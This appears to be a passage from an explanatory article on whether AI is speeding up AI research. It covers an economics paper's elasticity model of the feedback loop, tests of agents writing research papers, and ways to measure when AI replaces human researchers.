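Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, though bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict when the scores were this low. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have since released stronger models, so the result may not hold for long.

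It is also unclear how much AI progress requires this kind of research. Agents have beaten experts at improving a fixed score, such as the time needed to train a small model. If companies can make most of their progress by improving such scores, the agents' poor judgement about open questions will matter less.

### How strong is the loop?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines evidence of this kind to estimate feedback. The economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as researchers and computers for training, did not grow. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to full automation.

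Their method uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another, and multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. Suppose that making training methods 1 per cent more efficient makes models 2 per cent more capable, and that every 1 per cent of capability makes research 0.3 per cent more productive. Going round the loop turns 1 per cent into 0.6 per cent. Allowing for how much harder ideas become to find, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

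return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the ratio that earlier growth models called λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because the efficiency of training methods has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and computing for experiments. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. On that scale the third term is about 6.5. The middle term is almost unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

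To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. The two models are 16 points apart. If productivity had risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have added about 9 per cent. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have raised it more than ninefold. They therefore conclude that the loop is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. The true gain per point may be smaller, because they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high and because research depends on more than the speed of human tasks.

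But they also cite estimates of efficiency growth that range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and the conclusion depends on which estimate is right. The table repeats their calculation with both growth rates and three levels of uplift, including the two ends of the range for value in METR's survey.

| Uplift gained over 16 points | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if it rises tenfold |
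|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop passes 1 only if two badly measured numbers both take their highest values. The evidence therefore favours weak feedback, but the margin depends on those numbers. The calculation also averages over 16 points, although each point's effect has probably been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find them far more useful than before.

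Budgets offer another way to estimate the middle term. Cunningham and colleagues use older research to estimate that one index point is worth as much as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. How much that adds to all research depends on the share of the work those AI researchers do, which a company's spending on them should roughly reflect. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if the figure is 30 per cent, and if it is 15 per cent, the whole budget would not quite be enough. AI companies do not publish the share of their research budgets that they spend this way.

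### Narrow and broad capability

A single index hides differences between abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve training methods, from broad capability, which helps with other valuable work. Training methods can improve at an accelerating rate even if only narrow capability feeds back into them. Models could therefore improve quickly at writing faster code and raising test scores but much more slowly at running a business or choosing a research question. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had roughly this profile.

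If AI sped up only some parts of AI research, the acceleration would probably be brief. Some training code, for example, may already use half of a chip's capacity, so perfecting it could at most double its speed. The parts of training that AI can't improve would then limit further gains.

Shortages of computing power or data could also stop an acceleration. Some recent gains in training methods appear only at large scale, so a company might discover better methods but lack the computers to benefit from them. In a separate note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill consider these limits and do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They write that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities."

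### When an aid becomes a replacement

An AI agent, like a pocket calculator, can replace its user at one task and aid them at another. When it takes a job and returns a finished pull request, it has replaced the developer in writing that code. It is still an aid in building the whole product, as long as a person contributes something by choosing the job and judging the result.

As in chess, an AI has replaced the person at a task when someone using it does no better than the AI alone. Kirgis and colleagues tested only the AI working alone. A fuller test would also give the same question and budget to a researcher with an agent, and have graders judge both papers without knowing who wrote them. Repeating this with new questions every few months would show whether the gap between the researcher with an agent and the AI alone was closing.

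Counting the people involved could be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company may keep its researchers because of regulation or slow adoption, even after AI could do their work equally well at the same cost. People can also stay in the process after they have stopped influencing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while about half continued to be approved without comment. A reviewer who approves everything only delays the work, so it would be more informative to record how often people overrule the AI and how often they are right. Overruling it correctly takes skill, and developers who used an AI assistant for a task with unfamiliar code learned less about that code.

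For a whole laboratory, the most useful thing to measure is how much adding researchers or computing speeds up progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling the researchers would greatly speed up the work, people are still doing something that AI can't. If it would make little difference, but doubling the computers that run AI researchers would help a great deal, AI has largely replaced the human researchers. Managers may guess badly, so randomly varying staff and computing across teams would be better, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive.

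According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes it is on a path where AI makes research far more efficient while people continue to set the direction. Research could still accelerate rapidly on that path. METR criticized Anthropic's earlier report for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it. In the growth models, too, progress can start to accelerate while people still do part of the work, so a company that waited until it no longer needed any human researchers could notice the acceleration too late.
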